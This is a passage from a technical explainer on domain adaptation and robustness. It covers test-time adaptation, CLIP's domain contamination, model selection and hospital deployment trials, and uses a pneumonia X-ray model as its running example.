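| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.87 | 43% | about 750 |
| 1 (full reweighting) | 0.375 | 3.5 | 70% | about 390 |

The intermediate weights keep more of the data's precision, but night scenes still count for less than they should.

Unlabelled data isn't enough to find the right radii, because the target radius has to cover the difference in labelling between the domains, and measuring that difference requires target labels. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar set the radii in their simulation using the true target distribution. The value of $\tau$ with the lowest average target risk was 0.64, while the value selected by their theoretical bound was 0.485. With the 2,000 source examples they used, the bound was also above 1, the largest possible loss, so it gave no guarantee about performance. When there is no outside information about the radii,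 they suggest trying several values of $\tau$ to see how much the predictions change.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe the uncertainty about labels by training one classifier per source and assuming that the target's labelling is some mixture of these classifiers. If three hospitals' classifiers put the chance of pneumonia for an X-ray at 30%, 80% and 90%, the possible mixtures cover everything from 30% to 90%. A fourth hospital where the chance is 10% would fall outside that range.

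Training repeats three steps on the unlabelled target images:

1. Move each image's features a short distance in the direction that increases the loss.
2. Give more weight to the source classifiers whose answers the current model matches worst.
3. Train the model to match the weighted average of the source classifiers' answers.

The first step protects against having too few target images to represent the target well. Kim and colleagues tested the method on pictures of digits, with either 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per class. The scores below are for the version that used no target labels for tuning:

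| Source and target | Target images per class | Source only | Best competing method | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwriting (MNIST) | 100 | 59.6% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 59.6% | 66.8% | 85.1% |
| MNIST to postal digits | 100 | 63.4% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| | 10 | 63.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% |
| Postal digits to MNIST | 100 | 60.4% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| | 10 | 60.4% | 87.0% | 87.6% |

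The method's advantage is large in the first pair and very small in the last. The gains are more impressive because the competing methods used a few target labels for tuning. However, every experiment had only one real source. The researchers drew ten random samples from it and treated them as ten sources. These samples differ mostly by chance, so the results don't show how well the method would use real differences between hospitals.

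They also reported 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA without target labels, compared with 48.4% and 35.5% for ordinary training. The target in these tests was the smallest group, which the researchers had removed from the source, and all the images in that group have the same correct answer. A model that always answered "blond" would score 100% on the CelebA target, so the higher score there could mean that the model recognises hair colour better or just that it answers "blond" more often.

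In the same experiments, group DRO scored 61.4% on Waterbirds and 63.0% on CelebA when a group was missing from the training data. With labelled examples of that group, it scored 90.6% and 89.3%.

### Varying the data by augmentation

Builders can also widen the training data directly through augmentation, which means changing the images they have and keeping the labels. The choice of changes plays much the same role as an ambiguity set. For example, builders who vary the brightness of their X-rays are preparing for scanners that differ in brightness.

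*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews more than 40 methods for labelling every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models train on computer-generated scenes and have to work on real ones. Some methods randomise colours. One, PASTA, splits each image into coarse and fine patterns and alters the fine ones most. Others give an image the style of another picture by matching the mean and variance of its features to that picture's. Newer methods use image generators to produce realistic street scenes, and one of these, DIDEX, then uses the generated scenes as the target for ordinary domain adaptation.

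An augmentation is safe only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. One method in the review distorts the shapes of objects, which is reasonable for cars but could change the diagnosis in an X-ray of an enlarged heart. Blurring an X-ray until early pneumonia disappears would train the model to predict disease where the image no longer shows any. Adding variety can also make results worse. In one method that borrows styles from paintings, very simple and very complex paintings had this effect and had to be filtered out.

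Many of these methods take their styles from real photographs. Schwonberg and Gottschalk accept this as a practical choice but object that it makes comparisons unfair, because the models are supposed to have no exposure to real images before testing. The same objection applies on a much larger scale to models pretrained on web data.

### How much of a pretrained model's robustness comes from familiar data

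CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, does well on sketches, paintings and cartoons, where models trained mainly on photographs had done poorly. Its training data come from the web, which has many images of these kinds, so its success may not show that it generalises to new domains, although researchers often took it as evidence of that.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and similar pictures. CLIP had therefore still trained on many images in the same style as the test images, which the researchers call domain contamination.

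To remove it, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train domain classifiers. They then filtered about 200 million images, keeping only those that the classifiers assigned with high confidence. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP from scratch on different selections of the same total size and tested it on images that they had filtered in the same way:

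| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so collecting more photographs did not close the gap. Some ability did carry over from natural images, since models that had seen more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

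The experiment used one fairly small version of CLIP and covered only one kind of shift. The researchers infer from earlier work that other models would behave similarly. Even so, the result is a good reason for caution about pretrained models' benchmark scores. For example, the largest CLIP model's near-perfect score on PACS is probably due in large part to its having seen similar styles in pretraining.

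A model's familiarity with web images is an advantage when the deployment data are similar. However, its score on web images is an unreliable predictor of performance on data that the web doesn't contain, such as X-rays from a new type of scanner. Testing the model on a small labelled set of private images from that scanner is much better.

### General models against specialised ones

Broadening a training set can reduce accuracy on the original domain only slightly. In the CLIP experiment, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by 0.75 points and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. The broader model is therefore more accurate overall if renditions make up more than about 3% of the deployment data. A company that only classifies photographs would do slightly better with the narrow model.

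Specialised training can matter far more when the general model has seen little of the target domain. In Tran and colleagues' small test on financial news, the unadapted FinBERT did far better than the unadapted general models, but the largest general model overtook it after two steps of adaptation. That model had only 8 billion parameters, so the test is weak evidence about the much larger models now in use.

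The Office-Home results suggest that, for images, switching to a newer general model can achieve more than changing the adaptation method. Builders considering a specialised model should therefore compare it with a current general model, using labelled examples that neither model is likely to have seen.

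## When the target becomes visible only after deployment

Suppose a clinic buys the pneumonia model but can't send the builders any X-rays in advance. The builders learn about the clinic's scanner and patients only once the model is in use and unlabelled images arrive. The model can adjust to these images as it runs, which is called test-time adaptation. Alternatively, the builders can train the model beforehand to take a sample of a new clinic's images as an extra input.

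Either way, the model has the same kind of information as in unsupervised domain adaptation, but it has to start making predictions before much of that information has arrived. With test-time adaptation, usually nobody checks an update before it affects patients, either.

### Normalisation and entropy

The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. It changes only a network's normalisation layers, which contain less than 1% of the parameters. Each of these layers takes a feature $x$ and computes

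$$\bar x = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma \bar x + \beta$$

Normally, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training. For each incoming batch of images, Tent does the following:

1. It replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the mean and standard deviation of the batch. If a new scanner adds the same amount to a feature in every image, this removes the difference.
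2. It predicts a probability $p_c$ for each class $c$ and gives these predictions as its answers.
3. It computes the entropy of each prediction, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero if the model is certain and highest if all classes are equally likely.
4. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to reduce the average entropy. The new values apply from the next batch.

Tent minimises entropy because confident predictions are right more often. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new normalisation statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained for robustness with adversarial noise. Wang and colleagues shuffled the images, so each batch contained a random mix of classes. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

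Tent works with any trained network that has suitable layers, whereas test-time training requires the builders to train the network before deployment on an extra task that needs no labels, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated. During use, the network keeps learning the extra task from new images. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that this helps only if the extra task is well aligned with the main one.

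### How a one-sided batch misleads both steps

Both parts of Tent can fail if most of a batch belongs to one class. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, analyse a simple case with one feature. Suppose the feature averages 2 for patients with pneumonia and −2 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half the training patients have pneumonia, so the model predicts pneumonia for values above 0. Normalising with a large batch moves this threshold to the batch's mean:

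| Batch | Mean | Error with the old threshold | Error with the threshold at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner adds 1 to every value, 50% have pneumonia | 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Same scanner, 75% have pneumonia | 1 | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| Same scanner, 90% have pneumonia | 1.6 | 2.3% | 31.0% |

The first two batches both have a mean of 1, but moving the threshold helps in one and hurts in the other. When pneumonia is more common, the threshold should be lower, because even a slightly low value is then more likely to come from a sick patient. The best threshold for the last batch is about −0.55, so normalisation moves the threshold in the wrong direction.

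Minimising entropy can then reinforce the mistake. For example, a patient in the last batch might have pneumonia and a feature value of 1.2. If the model's probabilities were accurate on the training data, it would originally have given this patient a 99% chance of pneumonia. Normalisation reduces that to 9%. Doubling $\gamma$ would lower the entropy of every prediction in the batch and reduce this patient's probability to 1%.

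Changing $\beta$ moves the threshold away from most patients' values, which happens to help in this batch. But if all the patients had pneumonia, the threshold would start in the middle of their values. Moving it either way would then reduce the entropy, even if every patient ended up classified as healthy. The changes to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ also carry over to later batches, which may have a normal mix of patients.

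Small batches cause errors even when the classes are balanced, because the mean of a few patients is noisy. Jhawar and Wang prove that moving the threshold to the mean helps only if the scanner has shifted the feature by more than a critical amount. With $n$ patients, that amount is roughly $\sqrt{5/n}$ in this example, or 0.56 for 16 patients and 0.28 for 64. With a single patient, the mean is the patient's own value, so the normalised value is always 0. (Image networks keep some information in this case, because they compute each feature at many positions in the image.)

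Mixed batches can hide a shift completely. If half the images come from a scanner that adds 1 and half from one that subtracts 1, the mean stays at 0. Normalisation then does not move the threshold, and the error remains 8.0% on both scanners.

### Results with small, ordered and mixed batches

Adaptation often works well on large batches with a single kind of shift. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) used batches of 200 small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 points, and new normalisation statistics alone raised it by 12.2, so most of the gain did not come from minimising entropy. Tent's gain was 4 points at the mildest level and 25 at the most severe. Each method they tested made results worse in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, all of them mild corruptions on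 which the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

Adaptation can also help with natural shifts. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 11.34% when models move between face datasets. Entropy methods did best when the target images were clean, and other methods did better on noisier or more distant targets.

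Without labels, builders struggle to tell which method suits their target. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of ten methods, found that choosing good settings is extremely difficult. The methods also handled label shift and changes in misleading correlations poorly. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) tested ways of choosing the settings without test labels. Only strategies that used some supervision, such as a few labelled test images or the pretraining data, worked consistently.

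Very small batches remain a problem for many methods. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested three methods on images whose corruption changes gradually. Their accuracy was between 17% and 26% with four images per batch, between 0.1% and 6.5% with two, and close to random guessing with one. The paper suggests storing images until there are enough for a larger batch. A clinic can do this if the model keeps giving unadapted answers in the meantime.

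Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, avoid batch statistics. Their method, OriTTA, works out from the original classifier where each class's features should lie, and moves only features that are already close to the right place. It also stores one recent image per predicted class. If the model starts giving most of these images the same label, the method restores the original model. With one image at a time on ImageNet-C, the average accuracies for ResNet-50 were:

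| Method | Shuffled images | One class after another |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 24.9% |
| EATA, which adapts only to selected images | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| DeYO, which also selects images | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | – |

Some complete failures don't show up in averages. Tent's accuracy on shuffled images was 69.8% when only the brightness had changed and 1.5% in fog. In 100 runs on the fog images, some recent methods collapsed up to two thirds of the time, while OriTTA never did.

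Whether to adapt at all can depend on the order of the images. Jhawar and Wang tested five options, including leaving the model alone, on the same images in random order and in an order that placed related images next to each other. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 comparisons on one benchmark and in 33 of 36 on another. Across all 675 simulated deployments on the first benchmark, leaving the model alone was best about half the time, but always doing so gave accuracy 5 points lower on average than choosing the best option each time. These proportions depend on which deployments the researchers simulated.

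They also trained a selector to choose between the options using 11 numbers that describe how the original model's outputs vary over the stream. On the second benchmark, it picked the best option in 93% of deployments, while keeping the original model was the best option in 46%. On the first benchmark, a selector that used order lost its advantage when the deployments were more random.

*Ramen* (2026) reports that most methods did noticeably worse on mixed domains than when they adapted to each domain separately. One exception was a benchmark whose domains had different class frequencies. Mixing them made the batches more balanced, which helped Tent.

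Adapting a model after deployment might be difficult in a clinic, where X-rays arrive one at a time from several scanners and pneumonia cases cluster in winter. Builders should therefore test adaptation on recorded streams from their source hospitals, in the original order, before enabling it in deployment.

### Models that take a sample of the new domain as input

Tent applies the same adaptation rule wherever it runs. Blanchard and colleagues, who started from the problem of unlabelled blood cells, instead learn the rule from the source domains. Their model computes $f(S, x)$, where $S$ is a set of unlabelled inputs from the same domain as $x$. In the threshold example, if the source hospitals' means differ mainly because of their scanners, the model can learn to move the threshold with the mean, but if they differ mainly because of their pneumonia rates, it can learn to move the threshold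 slightly the other way.

Blanchard and colleagues measure the similarity of two examples by multiplying the similarity of the two inputs by the similarity of their domains:

$$k\big((S_1,x_1),(S_2,x_2)\big) = k_P(S_1,S_2)\,k_X(x_1,x_2)$$

A labelled cell from an earlier patient therefore has more influence if it resembles the new cell and the two patients' cells are similarly distributed. They prove that the best model of this kind is as good as one designed for the new domain if $P(x)$ determines $P(y \mid x)$. This is plausible for blood cells, since experts label them by looking at a plot of all the patient's cells. It is less plausible for X-rays if two hospitals with similar images can have different diagnostic standards.

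Newer versions use a neural network to summarise the sample. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* proves that the sample can help only if two conditions hold:

- The sample reveals more about the domain than a single input does.
- The relation between inputs and labels differs between domains.

The sample therefore doesn't help a flexible model under pure covariate shift. Builders can check the first condition by training one domain classifier on single images and another on groups of images from the same hospital. If both identify the hospital equally well, the sample adds nothing.

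These models keep their parameters fixed during use, so mistakes don't accumulate as they can in Tent. They can still fail if the new domain is unlike any of the training domains. The paper proposes measuring how far the new sample's summary is from those of the training domains and switching to a more robust model if it is too far.

The approach also needs many source domains, and even then the gain can be small, as it was for the Amazon reviewers. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) reports significant gains on new domains from a model that uses unlabelled inputs as they arrive, and compares this to how language models learn from their prompts.

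### Examples in a language model's prompt

Builders can put examples from the new setting into a language model's prompt, which changes its answers but not its parameters. If the examples have labels, this is a form of supervised adaptation. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, tested this method on two Llama models. One task was to sort bank customers' requests into 77 categories. The smaller model's accuracy rose until the prompt contained about 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. Changing the order of the examples changed accuracy by 2% to 3%.

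Examples similar to the current request worked best in short prompts, but randomly selected examples worked better in long ones, probably because similar examples become repetitive. Translation, where answers are open-ended, improved only slightly. Both models date from 2024, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models.

Soon after deployment there may be few labelled examples or none. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) describes experiments in which giving a model problems without solutions substantially improved its performance, perhaps by indicating which of its existing skills to use. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, prove that adding unlabelled inputs to a few labelled examples can increase accuracy. But *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that a transformer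 with only one layer can't use the unlabelled inputs.

The model can also label the new examples itself. *From Source Bias to Target Evidence* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. When there were too few suitable source examples for a question, adding self-labelled images from the target raised accuracy from 28.2% to 32.2%. About 74% of the added labels were correct. Wrong labels can mislead the model much as they do in self-training before release, but their effect is easier to undo because the builders can delete the examples from the prompt.

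### When a known target drifts

A target that the builders have already adapted to can change. They then have to notice the change and decide whether to adapt again. Several signals can help:

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic reports a new scanner or patient group | Often before the change | Changes that nobody notices or reports |
| A domain classifier can tell recent images from older ones | Once enough new images arrive | A new diagnostic standard for the same images |
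| The model becomes less certain or flags a different share of patients | Once enough new images arrive | Confident mistakes |
| Accuracy falls in a labelled audit | After the diagnoses are confirmed | Changes that end before the labels arrive |

High entropy can be a useful warning of low accuracy. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 20 methods, reports a correlation of −0.93 between a batch's entropy and its accuracy. But methods like Tent deliberately lower entropy, so a drop no longer means that accuracy has improved. Builders who use such a method should measure entropy with a fixed copy of the original model.

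Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the data do not change and the builders run an independent test at the 5% level every week, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It therefore makes sense to treat an alarm from unlabelled data as a reason to label some images, and to adapt only if those labels confirm a problem.

Labels can take a long time to arrive. Suppose the clinic labels 50 random X-rays a week, confirming each diagnosis takes four weeks, and the model has been right 92% of the time. If accuracy falls to 80%, the builders have about an 80% chance of detecting the drop from the first 50 labels, which are complete five weeks after the change. If accuracy falls only to 88%, they need about 200 labels for a 50% chance of detecting it, which takes eight weeks. A winter outbreak could be over by then, and a model adapted to it would not suit later patients.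 The earliest labels can also be misleading if doctors confirm severe cases faster than mild ones.

Even when labels arrive promptly, frequent retraining can be worse than keeping a stable model. In the earlier linear example with 20 features, a model trained on $n$ target labels had an excess error of about $20/n$. If the builders train a new model each month on that month's 400 labels, its excess error is at least 0.05. A stable model trained on 4,000 labels starts at 0.005. If gradual drift adds $0.001k^2$ after $k$ months, the stable model's excess error is 0.041 after six months and 0.054 after seven, so it is the better choice for the first six months. Combining old and new data, or penalising large changes when refitting, can do better than either option.

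Continuous updating without labels has an additional risk, because the model learns from its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues studied a method that adjusts the prompt of the image model CLIP and normally resets it after every image. When they removed the resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended at around 3%. Such a collapse isn't inevitable, since Guha Majumdar and Saha found none when they ran Tent on 256 consecutive batches with changing corruptions. Regularly resetting the model to a tested version limits the damage but also discards anything useful it has learned since the last reset.

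A method can benefit from a changing mix of classes without updating the model's parameters. When Huang and colleagues showed CLIP all the images of one class before moving on to the next, most methods did about as well as the unadapted model or worse. MOON, which classifies a batch jointly and estimates which classes are currently common, reached 71.0%. It does well because it uses the unusual class mix to help classify the images, whereas Tent's normalisation responds as if the images themselves had changed.

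### Rules on changing a released model

Builders may not be able to update a released model freely. In the United States, a manufacturer may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change an AI-based medical device. Manufacturers can describe planned changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, they can make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still require a new application.

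The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025. It replaced a version from December 2024. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, that version recommended that a plan include:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
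- an assessment of their impact.

The recommendations are not legally binding, but a manufacturer still needs the agency to authorise its plan.

Yearly recalibration would fit into such a plan. The manufacturer could specify how many labelled X-rays it will collect, which parameters it will change and how accurate the new version must be before it replaces the old one. Continuous test-time adaptation is harder to justify in advance, because every clinic would end up with a different model and nobody would have tested the version in use. A model with fixed parameters that takes a sample of images as input may be easier to validate, since the manufacturer can test its response to samples from many hospitals before release.

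## Comparing the candidates and making the choice

By now the builders may have several models for the fourth hospital. One was trained on pooled data, another was adapted with the hospital's own X-rays, and a third is robust to a range of scanners. The builders are making a different claim about where each model will work, so each needs a different test.

### A test for each claim

An adapted model has to work at one target, so the builders test it on the random sample of labelled X-rays they set aside from that target.

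All candidates should be tested on the same X-rays. Suppose one model gets 80 of 400 wrong and another gets 68 wrong, a difference of 3 percentage points. If each model had its own set of 400, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.4 points. On a shared set, only the X-rays that exactly one model gets wrong count towards the difference. If the first model alone is wrong on 24 and the second alone on 12, the margin falls to about 2.9 points.

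Separate test sets can be hard to avoid. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) compares models that predict antibiotic resistance at four sites. At one site, the researchers tested the single-site model on a median of 18,869 cultures and the pooled model on 3,729, because the pooled model's test set did not include the other cultures. They note that the comparison is not matched by patient.

Domain generalisation is meant to work at hospitals that supplied no data. Leave-one-domain-out validation tests this by holding out each source hospital in turn, so three hospitals give only three results. If the errors are 10%, 12% and 20%, the average is 14%, but a 95% prediction interval for a fourth hospital runs from zero to about 40%. With nine hospitals and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 1% to 27%. Both intervals assume that errors follow a normal distribution across hospitals,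 and three results are too few to confirm this.

Before training a robust model, the builders should write down the conditions it must withstand. They might claim that its error stays below 15% if at most 40% of X-rays are faint. If the model errs on 8% of clear X-rays and 22% of faint ones, its error at that limit is 13.6%, and it would reach 15% if half were faint. At least one test condition should be absent from training, such as a scanner whose images the builders have set aside. Otherwise the test only confirms that training achieved its objective.

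### How tuning on the target flatters a method

Some methods do well only when researchers choose their settings with labelled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings. On ColoredMNIST, the average accuracies over its three domains were:

| Data used to choose the settings | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from all sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
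| Left-out source domains | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Labelled target examples | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's lead of almost 12 points depends on target labels. On average across all seven datasets, IRM is 1.0 point behind pooled training without tuning on the target and 0.3 points ahead with it. This reversal is entirely due to ColoredMNIST, since IRM stays behind on average across the other six datasets.

Luck also inflates the best model's score. If ten models are all right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 86% on 100 test X-rays. This inflation also occurs when researchers use the target data only to pick a final version. *ARMD-Predict* acknowledges that its results at one site were not an independent test, because the researchers chose among pooled models by their average performance there.

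The simplest remedy is to run the final test on a fresh target sample. Researchers with several domains can also reserve one for choosing settings, an option in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several target domains at once, because it is harder to fit the settings to all of them.

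Leave-one-domain-out validation needs no target data, but it is not clearly the best way to choose settings. *OoD-Bench* (2021) points out that the method takes many training runs with many sources and removes much of the training data with few. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, pooled training averaged 67.0% with settings chosen on held-out source examples and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation. Most of that gap comes from ColoredMNIST, where leaving out one of the two sources leaves a single domain for training. On the other six datasets, the gap is 0.8 points.

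Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that combines the two. It kept the 16 of 64 settings that did best on held-out source examples, then picked the one with the highest value of average accuracy on left-out sources minus the standard deviation between sources. He developed the rule on two image benchmarks, fixed it, then tested it on 14 target domains from two other benchmarks.

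The rule changed accuracy by +0.1 points compared with using held-out source examples alone (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). It was more accurate on five targets and less accurate on nine, although its choice always scored better on left-out sources. Across five training runs per target, the more accurate option varied between runs on 11 of the 14 targets, so the builders should repeat training before they trust a small difference.

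Zaveri's interval is too wide to rule out a useful gain, and he used only one small pretrained network. Still, held-out source examples are a reasonable basis for choosing settings, and using them takes less computation. Leave-one-domain-out validation remains useful for estimating the error at a new hospital. For a fair estimate, the builders must choose the settings again each time without using data from the left-out hospital.

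### Baselines that belong in every comparison

Every comparison should include a well-tuned pooled model and, if there are target labels, a model trained on the target alone. Without the second, the builders may not notice how much accuracy they are giving up. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) gives an example from three Dutch hospitals. A model pooled from two of them scored 71.1 at the third, slightly better than either hospital's own model. A local model at the third scored 76.5. (The scale is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not, here in per cent.)

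The comparison should also include the unchanged source model. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes a model transferred from hospital ultrasound machines to a cheap handheld probe. Its measurements differed from the hospital record by 17.1 mm. Fine-tuning on two images made it significantly worse, and no larger training set made it significantly better. The local labels were part of the problem, because the experts' tracings differed from the hospital record by 10.4 mm. Even a model that reproduced those tracings perfectly could have removed only 6.6 mm of the error.

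A model with a higher average can also do worse on some classes. In *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (2026), models trained at a second hospital found more lesions of three types than the first hospital's model did, but fewer of two others. If one of those two types is the most dangerous, the hospital may prefer the model with the lower average.

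### Working out the break-even points

Once the tests are done, the choice depends on where the builders expect to use the model. Take two possible settings and three finished models:

| | Error in setting A | Error in setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to A | 5% | 30% |
| Adapted to B | 28% | 6% |
| Robust | 12% | 13% |

Let $p$ be the probability that the deployment setting is A. The expected errors, in per cent, are

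$$30 - 25p, \qquad 6 + 22p, \qquad 13 - p$$

for the three models in the same order. Adapting to A beats the robust model if $30-25p < 13-p$, which means $p > 17/24$, or about 0.71. Adapting to B beats it if $6+22p < 13-p$, which means $p < 7/23$, or about 0.30. Between those points the robust model is best. At $p = 0.5$ it errs on 12.5% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the model adapted to A and 17% for the one adapted to B.

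These points are only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate them. With 400 test cases per setting, the robust model's error rates have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If its true error rates were 15% and 16%, its range would shrink from 0.30–0.71 to 0.43–0.58.

The builders may be able to find out which setting they face by asking the hospital. If they then pick the matching model, their expected error is $6-p$, 7 points below the robust model's for any $p$. Asking therefore lowers the expected error by 7 points when they would otherwise choose the robust model. It helps less if they are already fairly sure of the setting. At $p = 0.95$, they would choose the model adapted to A without asking, and asking would lower the expected error by only 1.2 points.

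A limit on the worst error can determine the choice without any probabilities. If the hospital won't accept an error above 20% in any setting that might occur, only the robust model qualifies. A limit of 29% rules out only the model adapted to A. The robust model is then best wherever that model was, and adapting to B is still best below 0.30.

The builders can also compare the candidates on a weighted average of expected error and worst error. If the worst error has a weight of 20%, the break-even points move to about 0.14 and 0.89. If its weight is above about 32%, the robust model is best for every $p$.

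### One model or one per site

A hospital group may have sites of both kinds. If it knows where each X-ray comes from, it can run both adapted models, and $p$ becomes the share of X-rays from A. The average error is again $6-p$, 7 points lower than the robust model's. Even if 10% of X-rays go to the wrong model, the errors rise only to 7.3% at A and 8.4% at B, still well below the robust model's 12% and 13%.

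Suppose a separate model costs the group $20,000 per site each year for labelling, checking and maintenance, and an error costs $100 on average. Seven fewer errors per 100 X-rays would save $7 per X-ray, so a separate model would pay for itself at a site with more than about 2,900 X-rays a year. The group could adapt the model at its large sites and use the robust model at its small ones.

The same costs move the break-even points when the builders can prepare only one model for an uncertain setting. At 10,000 X-rays a year, $20,000 is $2 per X-ray, equivalent to 2 percentage points of error. Adapting to A is then worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.79, and adapting to B only if it is below 0.22. These calculations do not account for the delay at a site that has to wait for its labels before it can use any model.

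A middle option is to train one model per type of site. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) covers five academic and two community hospitals. Training on all seven improved AUROC by 0.04 on average for both types. Pretraining on community hospitals alone improved AUROC at those two hospitals by 0.05, but the difference between the two gains is well within the variation between sites. Fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community data made the model steadily worse at the academic hospitals.

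### Trials at hospitals

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared ways of taking over another hospital's model. The models screened emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs at four groups of English hospitals. Each group tried the models from the other three in three forms:

- unchanged;
- with a new decision threshold, chosen on local labelled data to catch 85% of infected patients;
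- fine-tuned on half of the local training data, also with a new threshold.

These are the averages, along with the AUROC of a model trained only on local data. Sensitivity is the share of infected patients that a model catches:

| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, unchanged or new threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
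| AUROC, local data only | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Sensitivity, unchanged | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, new threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, fine-tuned | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |

A new threshold doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. It produced most of the gain in sensitivity, but also more false alarms. At Portsmouth it caught 12 more of every 100 infected patients, and fine-tuning added only one more. Changing the threshold also needs no access to the model's parameters, which makes it a good first step for a hospital that has bought a closed product.

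Models trained only on local data had the highest AUROC everywhere except Bedfordshire, whose test set contained just 29 infected patients. The local models had twice as much local training data as the fine-tuned models, so the comparison does not show that the external model was useless.

Yang and colleagues also stress that, with every method, at least 95.9% of negative results were correct. This is weak evidence because infections were rare. At Birmingham, declaring every patient negative would have been correct for 95.6% of them.

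The "unchanged" models also received a simple form of unsupervised adaptation, because the researchers standardised each hospital's inputs with that hospital's own averages and variances. This standardisation may explain why a model trained on all four groups did worse than the unchanged models at three of them. Its training data had been standardised together, so the test inputs were on a different scale.

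Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, studied change over time at one Boston hospital. They treated each three-year period as a domain, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2016, and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. The outcomes were death, a long stay, sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and the need for a ventilator. They compared pooled training with IRM, group DRO and three alignment methods. They also tried the alignment methods with unlabelled data from up to 1,500 patients in the test period.

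No special method consistently outperformed pooled training. Some did significantly better on a task and others significantly worse, but AUROC differed by at most 0.05. Tuning on validation data from 2014 to 2016 tended to select penalties so weak that the methods hardly differed from pooled training. Stronger penalties did not help.

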